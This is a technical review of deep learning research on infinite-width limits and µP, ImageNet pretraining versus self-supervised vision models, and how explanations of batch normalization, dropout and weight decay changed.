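Features can still change during training at infinite width. Suppose we divide the output of the one-layer network by n instead of √n, and raise the learning rate in proportion to n. Each weight's effect on the output is now proportional to 1/n, so the weights of all n neurons have to change by about 1 to change the output by 1. This change does not shrink as the network gets wider. Several teams studied this limit for shallow networks in 2018.

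Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks of any depth. They considered every scheme in which the size of each layer's weights, their starting variance and the learning rate scale as powers of the width. Under some schemes the outputs diverge as width grows, and under others the network never changes. Yang and Hu proved that under all the rest, in the infinite-width limit, either the network's features change during training or the network follows a fixed kernel, but never both.

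A network with the standard parameterization becomes a kernel method in the infinite-width limit. Its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable, and at that rate its features don't change during training in the limit. Ordinary networks still learn features because their width is finite. Yang and Hu proposed maximal update parameterization (µP), which lets every layer change as much as possible without making the outputs diverge.

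"Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" tested the kernel and µP limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the text around it. Under the kernel limit, the vectors stayed essentially random. Under µP, the infinitely wide network separated the names of American cities from those of states. It also completed analogies better than finite networks, which came closer to its performance as they grew wider. The infinite µP network also beat both the kernel and finite networks at recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples.

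So the scaling, not the width, hurt the networks in the Vyas study. Vyas's team had chosen that scaling to match the theorems. Simon and colleagues describe a belief common among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one and that its finite size usually makes it worse. The Vyas result contradicts this hypothesis if the infinite network is the kernel, but is compatible with it if the infinite network is the one that learns features.

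### Learning rates that transfer

The analysis had a practical use in choosing learning rates. Training a model with billions of parameters many times to find the best rate is too expensive, and the best rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why with a simple linear network, f(x) = V·U x, where V and U are lists of n weights. In the standard setup, one training step adds a multiple of U to V. This adds the same multiple of U·U to the network's slope, and U·U is a sum of n squares, so it grows in proportion to n. A step that is right for a narrow network is therefore far too large for a wide one. µP divides the learning rate for V by n, so a step has about the same effect at every width. It adjusts the learning rate and starting values for U and V together, because correcting only one of them is not enough.

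For a transformer trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, the main changes are:

- the learning rates of the hidden and output layers shrink in proportion to 1/width;
- the output layer starts with smaller weights, with variance proportional to 1/width² instead of 1/width;
- attention scores are divided by the size of the vectors being compared, not by its square root.

When the researchers widened a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold under the standard setup but stayed nearly constant under µP. They then tuned a 40-million-parameter language model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining. Similarly, BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, beat its own published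 results when trained with settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model. Under µP, wider models also performed better throughout training.

The method does not transfer settings that control overfitting, such as dropout. Experiments with transformers, not the theory, support transfer across depths, batch sizes and training lengths. Simon and colleagues add that the mathematics describes what happens as width goes to infinity, while transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilize at the much smaller widths that people can train in practice. Later research suggests that a few statistics of the network do stabilize quickly under µP, but the explanation is incomplete. Even so, the study of infinitely wide networks gave practitioners a usable recipe, although its first description of training was wrong for practical networks.

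### Are today's largest models wide enough to be lazy?

Language models have become much wider than the networks that Vyas and colleagues tested, so some of them may be drifting toward the kernel limit. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the width at which this drift starts by training small, fully connected networks with standard starting weights on three image datasets. For each width, they measured how much the kernel grew during training relative to its starting size, and how many directions it effectively used for learning.

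The number of directions rose with width in narrow networks, then leveled off beyond a certain width. In most cases, the kernel's relative growth began to shrink at about the same width. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this as the point where feature learning starts to fade. This width was about 500 for images of digits and clothes, and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The corresponding layers are 14,336 wide in the language model Mistral-7B, and between 18,432 and 73,728 wide in Google's Gemma models.

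This does not show that language models are lazy. Nikolaou and colleagues used small training sets to make the transition visible, and they warn that the widths do not carry over directly to transformers. The transition occurred at a greater width on the harder dataset, and Lee and colleagues had already found that networks deviate more from their linearization when trained on more data. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so their transition should occur at much greater widths. If the theory is right, a model that uses µP should not become lazy at any width.

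The study also found that different mechanisms can produce similar scaling exponents. Error fell at about the same rate with more data as with more width, but the number of learning directions fell in one case and rose in the other. This does not weaken the Vyas result, since a difference in exponents is evidence of a difference in behavior. But matching exponents alone would not show that a network and a kernel learn in the same way.

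### What the kernel is still good for

The theorems about infinite networks remain true. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) still counts NTK theory among the most successful tools for analyzing how networks train and generalize, and credits it with reviving research on kernel regression.

Simon and colleagues defend the kernel limit as a solvable case. Physicists learn a great deal from the hydrogen atom, whose equations they can solve exactly, even though most matter is more complicated. Similarly, theorists can calculate a kernel model's expected test error from the structure of its data. These calculations reproduce several behaviors of real networks, including learning simple patterns first and improving as a power law with more data. But because its features don't change during training, the kernel limit often overestimates how much data a network needs,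 and Simon and colleagues think it is probably the wrong infinite limit to study.

The linear approximation may be more accurate for fine-tuning, where Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to it. This is plausible because a pretrained model already has useful features and may not need to change much. The relevant kernel is then that of the pretrained network rather than a randomly initialized one. Vyas's fixed learned kernels improved slowly with more data, which suggests that the approximation would get worse as the fine-tuning dataset grows, although that study did not include language models.

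Kernel methods also help with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. This is hard to do in an ordinary network without retraining. In a linearized network, the formula f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y gives the contributions directly, because the output is a weighted sum of the training labels. TRAK, which MIT researchers released in 2023, applies this idea to trained networks. It treats the network as linear around its final weights, computes its gradients, and compresses them by random projection to make the calculation feasible.

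## Did results on supervised ImageNet pretraining hold up?

Fine-tuning a pretrained network was routine in computer vision well before it became routine for language models. From about 2014 to 2020, most people who needed an image system started from a network that someone had already trained to classify ImageNet's labeled photographs. That training lowered the cross-entropy loss

L = −log p(y | x)

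where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y of image x. The user then removed the last layer, which held the scores for the 1,000 classes, and kept the rest as a "backbone" for a new task.

There are two main ways to reuse a backbone. In linear probing, the user freezes its weights and trains only a linear classifier on its features. In full fine-tuning, the user adds a new last layer and continues training all the weights. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy, while linear probing takes less compute and shows how useful the features are before any further training.

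People who pretrained networks on ImageNet labels believed that features learned on one large dataset help with other tasks. Many also assumed that the network with the best ImageNet accuracy was the best one to start from, and that human labels were the best source of features.

### Does ImageNet accuracy predict usefulness?

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet under the same settings and reused them on 12 other classification datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The datasets included images of foods, pets, cars, textures and scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Before averaging over the datasets, the researchers converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a one-point gain halves the errors at 98% but hardly changes them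 at 50%.

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.99 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | 0.55 |

The last figure combines small and large datasets, but the correlation was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images and 0.86 on the other five. So with enough data, a good ImageNet architecture was useful even without its ImageNet weights.

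The 0.99 correlation between ImageNet accuracy and linear-probe accuracy on other datasets depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues probed networks that other developers had released, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a set of training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, that only some developers had used. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they damaged the features enough to lower linear-probe accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. They affected fine-tuned networks much less.

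Pretraining also helped surprisingly little on two fine-grained datasets, which require identifying the exact model of a car or an aircraft. With pretraining, the best network's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.3% on cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft. ImageNet contains more car photographs than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 types, while the car dataset has 196. Pretraining still saved time, even when it did not improve the final accuracy much. Across the datasets, fine-tuning needed on average 17 times fewer steps than training from scratch to get close to its best result.

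Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets consisted of images from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and tuned the settings extensively for each. The table shows how much the score on each task (out of 100) rose for every 10 points of ImageNet accuracy, among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%.

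| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease from retinal photographs | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

Most networks already exceeded 99% on the satellite task, which left little room for improvement. Lack of room does not explain the retinal result, because larger images, extra data and more augmentation raised that score by at least 3 points. Fang and colleagues also repeated one of the 2018 experiments, on CIFAR-10, and again found a strong correlation, so their training setup did not cause the difference. They suspect that the source of the images matters most. But part of the contrast is statistical, because the 2018 correlations describe an average over 12 datasets, which smooths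 out differences between them, while the later study looked at each dataset separately.

More recent networks show a similar weakness. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 vision transformers on ecology tasks such as identifying species. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their scores, whereas a correlation of 0.99 would explain 98%. It also misranked 30% of the models that scored above 75% on ImageNet. The claim that ImageNet accuracy predicts usefulness therefore holds well on web photographs of everyday things for networks with the same training settings, and much less well elsewhere.

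### Object detection without pretraining

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. By 2018 nearly all detectors started from ImageNet weights, and researchers commonly believed that training one from scratch was difficult. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested this on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images with roughly seven labeled objects in each. The table gives the average precision of a detector built on ResNet-50, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and placing the boxes accurately.

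| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

A researcher who stopped at the usual 180,000 steps would have concluded that pretraining added 3.5 points. But that comparison leaves out the 100 passes through ImageNet that the pretrained network had already made. Besides training for longer, He and colleagues needed to change only the normalization method. The usual method works poorly when memory allows only a few large images per step. Pretrained detectors had avoided this problem by reusing statistics from ImageNet.

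Training from scratch still matched pretraining with a much larger network, and even with only 10,000 training images, where it scored 25.9 against 26.0. With fewer images it fell behind, scoring 9.3 against 16.0 with 3,500 images and 3.5 against 9.9 with 1,000. Tuning the settings for training from scratch raised the 3.5 only to 5.4. Training from scratch also did worse on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 15,000 images but fewer objects in each, scoring 77.6 against 82.7.

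These experiments refute the belief that accurate detectors need ImageNet pretraining, at least when the target dataset is large. Kaiming He's team called the practice a "historical workaround" for a shortage of data and computation, though they expected it to remain useful for some time because it shortens training so much. Training from scratch also scored about a point higher when the metric required boxes to fit tightly. Class labels identify what is in a photograph but not where it is, so training on them does little to make a network track exact positions.

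### Replacing the labels

Self-supervised methods for images existed at the time but gave much worse features than labels did. Early versions asked a network to restore the colors of a gray photograph, for example, or to put shuffled pieces back in order. Contrastive learning worked better. SimCLR, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of every photograph by random cropping, recoloring and blurring. It trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and other photographs different ones. For a copy with vector z, the loss is

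ℓ = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

z⁺ is the vector of the other copy, and the sum runs over z⁺ and the vectors of all the other photographs in the batch. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose z⁺ has similarity 0.9 to z, and 1,000 other vectors each have similarity 0.1. With τ = 1, z⁺ gets a probability of 0.2%, and the loss is about 6.1. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability to 75% and reduces the loss to about 0.29.

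This is the cross-entropy loss again, except that the network has to pick out the matching photograph instead of the right class. The random alterations determine what it learns. Without recoloring, for instance, it could match two crops by color and ignore the objects.

CLIP applies nearly the same loss to images and text. One network turns an image into z, another turns its caption into z⁺, and the captions of other images serve as negative examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. In linear probing, CLIP's features beat those of the best publicly available ImageNet model. CLIP can also classify images without further training by comparing them with written class names. When used this way, it was much more robust to changes in the type of image than supervised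 ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

Masked prediction adapts BERT's training task to images. The network receives a photograph with some patches hidden and must reconstruct their pixels or, in later versions, their features. The DINO family of models combines feature prediction with self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" given different crops of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so training needs no labels.

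### Supervised backbones in 2023

Supervised pretraining still did well in a large comparison two years after CLIP. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) tested publicly available backbones on classification, detection, segmentation (assigning pixels to objects) and image retrieval, in more than 1,500 training runs. A ConvNeXt trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, came first overall, followed by a supervised Swin transformer and then CLIP.

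That ranking is useful for choosing which available network to download. It doesn't isolate the value of labels, because most of the self-supervised backbones had trained on the original ImageNet, with about a tenth as many images. Among backbones pretrained on similar amounts of data, self-supervised and text-supervised ones did better at classification and retrieval, but supervised ones were still clearly better at detection and segmentation.

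This lead need not contradict He's finding that ImageNet labels add nothing to detection. Goldblum and colleagues deliberately avoided long training schedules, which most users cannot afford, and He's team had also found a benefit with short schedules. Goldblum and colleagues also left out nearly all very large networks and warned that the ranking might change at larger scales.

### Billions of images

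*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models, trained on 2 billion web images with captions as supervision, with DINO-style models of the same sizes, trained on the same images without captions. The researchers froze each vision network, connected it to the same language model, and scored the combination on 16 sets of questions about images. CLIP mostly stopped improving above 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and passed CLIP's average score at 5 billion. When the researchers trained on ImageNet alone, larger image-only models were no better than smaller ones.

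CLIP's main advantage had been in reading text and charts, which seems to require language. Fan and colleagues found that the choice of training images could make up for the lack of language in training. The table compares models with 2 billion parameters that each processed 2 billion examples, some of them repeated if the dataset was smaller than that.

| Model | Training images | Average score | Text and charts |
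|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Image-only | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Image-only | The 50% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Image-only | The 1.3% that show charts or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The last two rows are less fair to CLIP because the table has no CLIP model trained on the selected images. Language also played an indirect role, since a vision-language model selected those images. The best text-supervised model in the study, Google's SigLIP 2, still averaged 62.0 at high resolution, while the best image-only model averaged 59.9. The image-only model had about 17 times as many parameters, but SigLIP 2 had processed more than five times as many examples.

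*DINOv3* gives results for vision itself. Meta trained its main model on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. The table compares this model with other frozen networks. Segmentation scores are out of 100. Depth error measures mistakes in estimating distances within a room, so lower is better.

| Network | Supervision | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation | Depth error |
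|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5 | – | – |
| Perception Encoder | Text | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | Text | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv2 | None | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 | None | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 |

The ViT-22B figure comes from a slightly different test. ViT-22B trained on billions of labeled images, yet DINOv3 comes within about a point of it on ImageNet, where labels should help most. On a harder set of everyday objects in unusual positions, DINOv3 scored 79.0% and ViT-22B 74.3%. A detector built on the frozen DINOv3 reached an average precision of 66.1 on COCO, slightly better than the leading systems with fine-tuned backbones.

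So labels are not the best source of general visual features at this scale. It was reasonable to conclude that they were from the evidence in 2019, when self-supervised methods were weaker and had been trained on far fewer images.

The DINOv3 team also ran into a further problem with ImageNet accuracy as a guide. During a long training run it rose steadily, while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, because the features of individual patches became less specific to their location. The team corrected this with an extra loss,

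L = ‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

Each row of X holds the features of one patch, scaled to length 1, so XXᵀ contains the similarities between all pairs of patches. X₀ holds the corresponding features from an earlier stage of training. The loss preserves the earlier pattern of similarities but lets the features themselves change. In one test, the loss raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Choosing between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have favored the one that was much worse at segmentation.

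### Where pretrained vision networks are used now

The idea that general features transfer is now so widely accepted that few people would call it a finding. Backbones now also serve as the visual encoders that supply language models with images. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) notes that a main way to use these encoders is with frozen weights. In that setup, the language model takes the place of the linear classifier.

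Supervised ImageNet pretraining is still widely used, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, and it is still adequate for some purposes. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared two versions of a small ConvNeXt, one trained on ImageNet labels and one trained to imitate DINOv3. With frozen weights, they scored almost the same at outlining defects in steel, 62.0 and 62.4 out of 100. After full fine-tuning, the DINOv3 version led by about 10 points because the supervised version gained nothing from the extra training.

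Results in robotics are less consistent. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one study in which masked prediction on 4.5 million images gave better features for robot control than CLIP or ImageNet labels. In another, a simple network trained from scratch on randomly shifted images matched frozen pretrained networks.

ImageNet's photographs are also still used for training without their labels. DINOv3 doesn't need people to label its training images, but it still benefits from their decisions about which images to collect. A tenth of its training batches consisted of unlabeled ImageNet images, and its developers chose part of the remaining data for its similarity to existing research datasets. In a shorter test run, replacing unselected web images with this mixture raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%.

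## Why did explanations and habits in normalization and regularization change?

Normalization layers, which He and colleagues had to change to train object detectors from scratch, rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them at a steady size. Regularization is anything that limits overfitting during training. Batch normalization, the best-known normalization method, stayed popular after experiments contradicted its inventors' explanation of why it works. Dropout, a regularization method, limited overfitting as its inventors intended, but developers of large language models stopped using it because their models hardly overfit.

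### Internal covariate shift

Developers usually compute each training step from a small random batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed using the batch to rescale the input of every neuron. If a neuron receives the values x₁ to xₘ for the m examples, with mean μ and variance σ², the new layer computes

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, so the layer can still produce any scale and offset. For the inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They stay the same if earlier layers double all four inputs or add 10 to each. After training, fixed averages replace the batch's mean and variance, so the output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

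Batch normalization let an ImageNet classifier match its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speedup to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. As earlier layers train, the distribution of each later layer's inputs changes, so that layer has to keep readjusting. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of those inputs, which should reduce the readjustment needed.

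Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used the claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had not said how to measure the shift, so nobody could check whether batch normalization reduced it. But in 2015 another paper already called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt preferred how the 2014 dropout paper handled its speculative comparison with sexual reproduction, which it kept in a section labeled "Motivation". They also listed examples of the same fault in their own work.

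### Adding the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the activations right after each batch normalization layer. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than the unnormalized one.

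The noise may differ from the shift that training causes. It also stopped the unnormalized network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. But Santurkar and colleagues also measured the natural shift, by comparing a layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers below it. Batch normalization often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were nearly identical without normalization and almost unrelated with it, although the normalized network trained far better. These results refute the claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, at least under the definitions that have so far been precise enough to test.

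### A smoother loss surface?

In place of the old account, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. The gradient then changes less over the length of a step, so larger steps are safe. They supported this with measurements and with a theorem about a single layer. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's output on example i, and ĝᵢ the same slope after they insert batch normalization. Then

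Σĝᵢ² ≤ (γ²/σ²) [ Σgᵢ² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)² ]

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all m outputs together or scale them all by the same factor. The layer cancels such changes, so they can no longer affect the loss. But this analysis covers only one moment of training, so it doesn't show what the loss surface looks like along the training path.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) provides the most direct evidence against the account. Suppose the loss near a minimum is Sw²/2, where S is the sharpness, or curvature. A step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηS)w, which shrinks only if S is below 2/η. In the paper's experiments, which computed every step from the whole dataset, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there, with or without batch normalization. Batch normalization still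 made training faster. At a learning rate of 0.16, one network fitted its training data in 329 steps with it and 1,782 without it.

The same paper reinterprets some of Santurkar's measurements. In one, with a learning rate of 0.1, the effective smoothness of both networks hovered around 20, which is 2/0.1. In another, the batch-normalized network looked much smoother, but only at distances 30 times longer than a training step. That smoothness may explain why such networks tolerate larger steps, but not why they train faster at the same step size. The critique is strongest for whole-dataset training, but most practical training uses small batches. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) raises a separate difficulty by deriving that deep stacks of batch normalization layers make gradients explode.

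### Keeping residual blocks small

Another explanation, for residual networks, led to a working replacement for normalization. A residual block passes its input through a branch of a few layers and adds the result to the original input. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated how the signal grows through these blocks before training. Without normalization, each branch's output has the same variance as its input, so the total variance doubles at every block and reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 blocks. With normalization, each branch adds a variance of about 1, so the total after ℓ blocks is about ℓ. The next branch then contributes a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance, so deep blocks begin training by copying their input almost unchanged, which lets gradients pass through them easily.

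If that is what matters, a network without normalization should train when its branches start small. De and Smith tested this with SkipInit, which multiplies each branch by a trainable number that starts at zero. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| No normalization, full-strength branches | 93.0 | failed | failed |
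| No normalization, each block divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |
| SkipInit | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

Dividing by √2 keeps the signal from exploding but leaves the branches as strong as the shortcuts, so the third row shows that a stable signal is not enough.

De and Smith also disputed the conclusion of *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) that the main benefit is allowing larger learning rates. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without normalization, yet normalized networks were more accurate. Large learning rates helped only with large batches, where SkipInit fell behind batch normalization. However, De and Smith's account cannot cover every case, since batch normalization also improved Santurkar's convolutional network, which had no shortcuts.

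Researchers still repeat the older explanations as facts. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) treats internal covariate shift as a problem to solve, and *SeeDNorm* (2025) presents loss-surface smoothing as established.

### From batches to single tokens

Transformers never depended on batch normalization. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, list its practical drawbacks. The most important is that it makes the output for one example depend on the others, which lets a network exploit information that it should not have. That is a serious concern in sequence modeling, so language models adopted layer normalization. It uses nearly the same formula but takes the mean and variance over all the features of one token instead of over a batch. RMSNorm simplifies this further by leaving out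 the mean:

yₖ = γₖxₖ / √((1/C) Σxⱼ² + ε)

where C is the number of features. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek language models use it. Neither method holds the distribution of a given neuron's values fixed across examples, which was the stated purpose of batch normalization.

Brock and colleagues also removed normalization from image networks. They identified four benefits of batch normalization and found another way to get each one. Fixed scaling factors kept the residual branches small. Standardizing the weights kept the average activation from drifting upward with depth. Dropout and the random skipping of layers replaced the regularizing effect of noisy batch statistics. To train with large batches, they clipped a neuron's gradient whenever it was too large relative to the neuron's weights. The resulting NFNet reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record for training without extra data. A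 smaller version matched a leading batch-normalized network and trained up to 8.7 times faster. Research into why batch normalization works was therefore useful even though it produced no agreed explanation.

That left the belief that transformers need some form of normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained networks. For a single token the points lie on a straight line, because the layer subtracts one number and divides by another. But tokens with larger values have flatter lines, and in the deeper layers all the lines together form an S shape much like tanh. So Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer with

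y = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single trainable number. This function, Dynamic Tanh or DyT, needs no averages. A vision transformer reached 82.5% on ImageNet with it and 82.3% with layer normalization. In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm. When they removed the tanh and kept α, training diverged.

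SkipInit did badly in the same study, reaching only 74.1% with the vision transformer. Small residual branches explain much of what normalization does for deep residual networks, but they were not enough for this transformer. DyT also needed a carefully tuned starting value for α in language models, smaller for wider networks, and it struggled to replace batch normalization in older residual networks. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) warns that nothing in DyT's design guarantees stability at scale. However, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, a similar S-shaped function, outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA. These results refute the claim that transformers cannot train well without normalization, though RMSNorm remains a sound default.

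### Why language models dropped dropout

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They explained that it helps by preventing co-adaptation, in which a neuron learns a feature that is useful only in combination with particular other neurons. Such combinations may fit accidents of the training examples. If any of the other neurons can be switched off, each neuron has to learn something that is useful more generally.

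Hinton's team switched off each neuron with probability 0.5. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and Llama's developers reported no dropout. The rate fell mainly because language models had begun to train on so much text that, as *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes, even the largest typically did not finish one pass through it. Co-adaptation had little to do with the decline.

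A network that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Memorizing details peculiar to one sentence lowers the training loss only if that sentence appears again. When every batch is new, the loss measured before each update is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Dropout then has almost no overfitting to prevent, but its noise still slows learning.

Developers acted on this reasoning before anyone had tested it thoroughly. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, an open language model, with different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss, did best on tests of grammar and question answering, and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates gave worse results. Using dropout only for the first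 35% of training, which other researchers had recommended to reduce underfitting, also made the models worse. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so the study did not test models at the scale of current systems, but its results agree with what the developers of those systems already do.

They also found that one method of editing facts stored in BERT succeeded more often when the model was trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout discourages co-adaptation and so makes a network store several separate copies of a fact. A second editing method showed no such difference, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

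### When the data repeats

Single-pass pretraining no longer uses dropout, but the finding that dropout limits overfitting still holds when training repeats data. Liu, Bauer and Manning themselves used it for fine-tuning, where their models went through the data two or three times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested that, when data is scarce, training should use no dropout on the first pass and a higher rate on each later one. *No Train No Gain* similarly found that layer dropping, which skips whole layers at random during training, prevented overfitting over several passes but otherwise performed poorly.

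Verma's *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) shows how much repeating the training text can change the results of a comparison between layer normalization and DyT. Verma trained small language models with each method for 5,000 steps on text collections of different sizes. The table gives the loss on unseen text for models with 64 million parameters.

| Training tokens | Approximate passes | Layer normalization | DyT |
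|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 164 | 9.38 | 6.82 |
| 10 million | 16 | 4.26 | 4.51 |
| 118 million | 1.4 | 3.63 | 4.31 |

When trained on a million tokens, the normalized model memorized the text, and its training loss fell to 0.12. The DyT model memorized less, and its training loss stayed at 2.47. DyT's tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so it discards information about their size. About half the inputs fell in the flat region with the smallest dataset, compared with 23% with the largest. Verma therefore regards DyT as a hidden form of regularization. In support of this, adding dropout with p = 0.5 to the normalized model on 118 million tokens raised its loss to about the level of DyT's.

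The size of DyT's advantage on repeated text is less certain. Verma measured the loss after a fixed number of steps, and stopping the normalized model before it memorized the text would probably have narrowed the gap. The advantage also disappeared when models of 354 million parameters or more were trained on a million tokens. On 118 million tokens, DyT was worse at every size, by 10% to 28%. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who report that DyT matched normalization in much larger models, but they had tuned α for language models and trained on over a thousand times as much text. Verma found that a higher α reduced DyT's disadvantage on his largest dataset, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

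### What weight decay does

Weight decay is another regularizer, and developers kept it when they gave up dropout. It adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The traditional explanation is that small weights limit a network's capacity, so it computes a simpler function and overfits less. (Capacity is an unreliable guide to overfitting in any case, as the phenomenon of double descent shows.)

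van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that this cannot be right for weights whose output goes straight into a normalization layer. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number a multiplies its outputs by a, and normalization divides a out again. So the loss L, leaving out the penalty, satisfies

L(aw) = L(w)

∇L(aw) = ∇L(w)/a

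η_eff = η/‖w‖²

Differentiating the first line gives the second. The third follows because the neuron's output depends only on the direction of w. The gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖, and the angle through which a small step of a given size turns w is also roughly proportional to 1/‖w‖. Doubling the weights therefore leaves the function unchanged but cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter.

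Since changing the length of w does not change the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and every step makes w a little longer. Without weight decay, the weights would keep growing and learning would gradually stall. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, and the growth and shrinkage eventually balance at an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (van Laarhoven's paper prints √(η/λ), but its own formulas for the length of the weights give √(ηλ), which matches *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019).) Stronger weight decay therefore makes a network learn faster, although people had used it to constrain the network.

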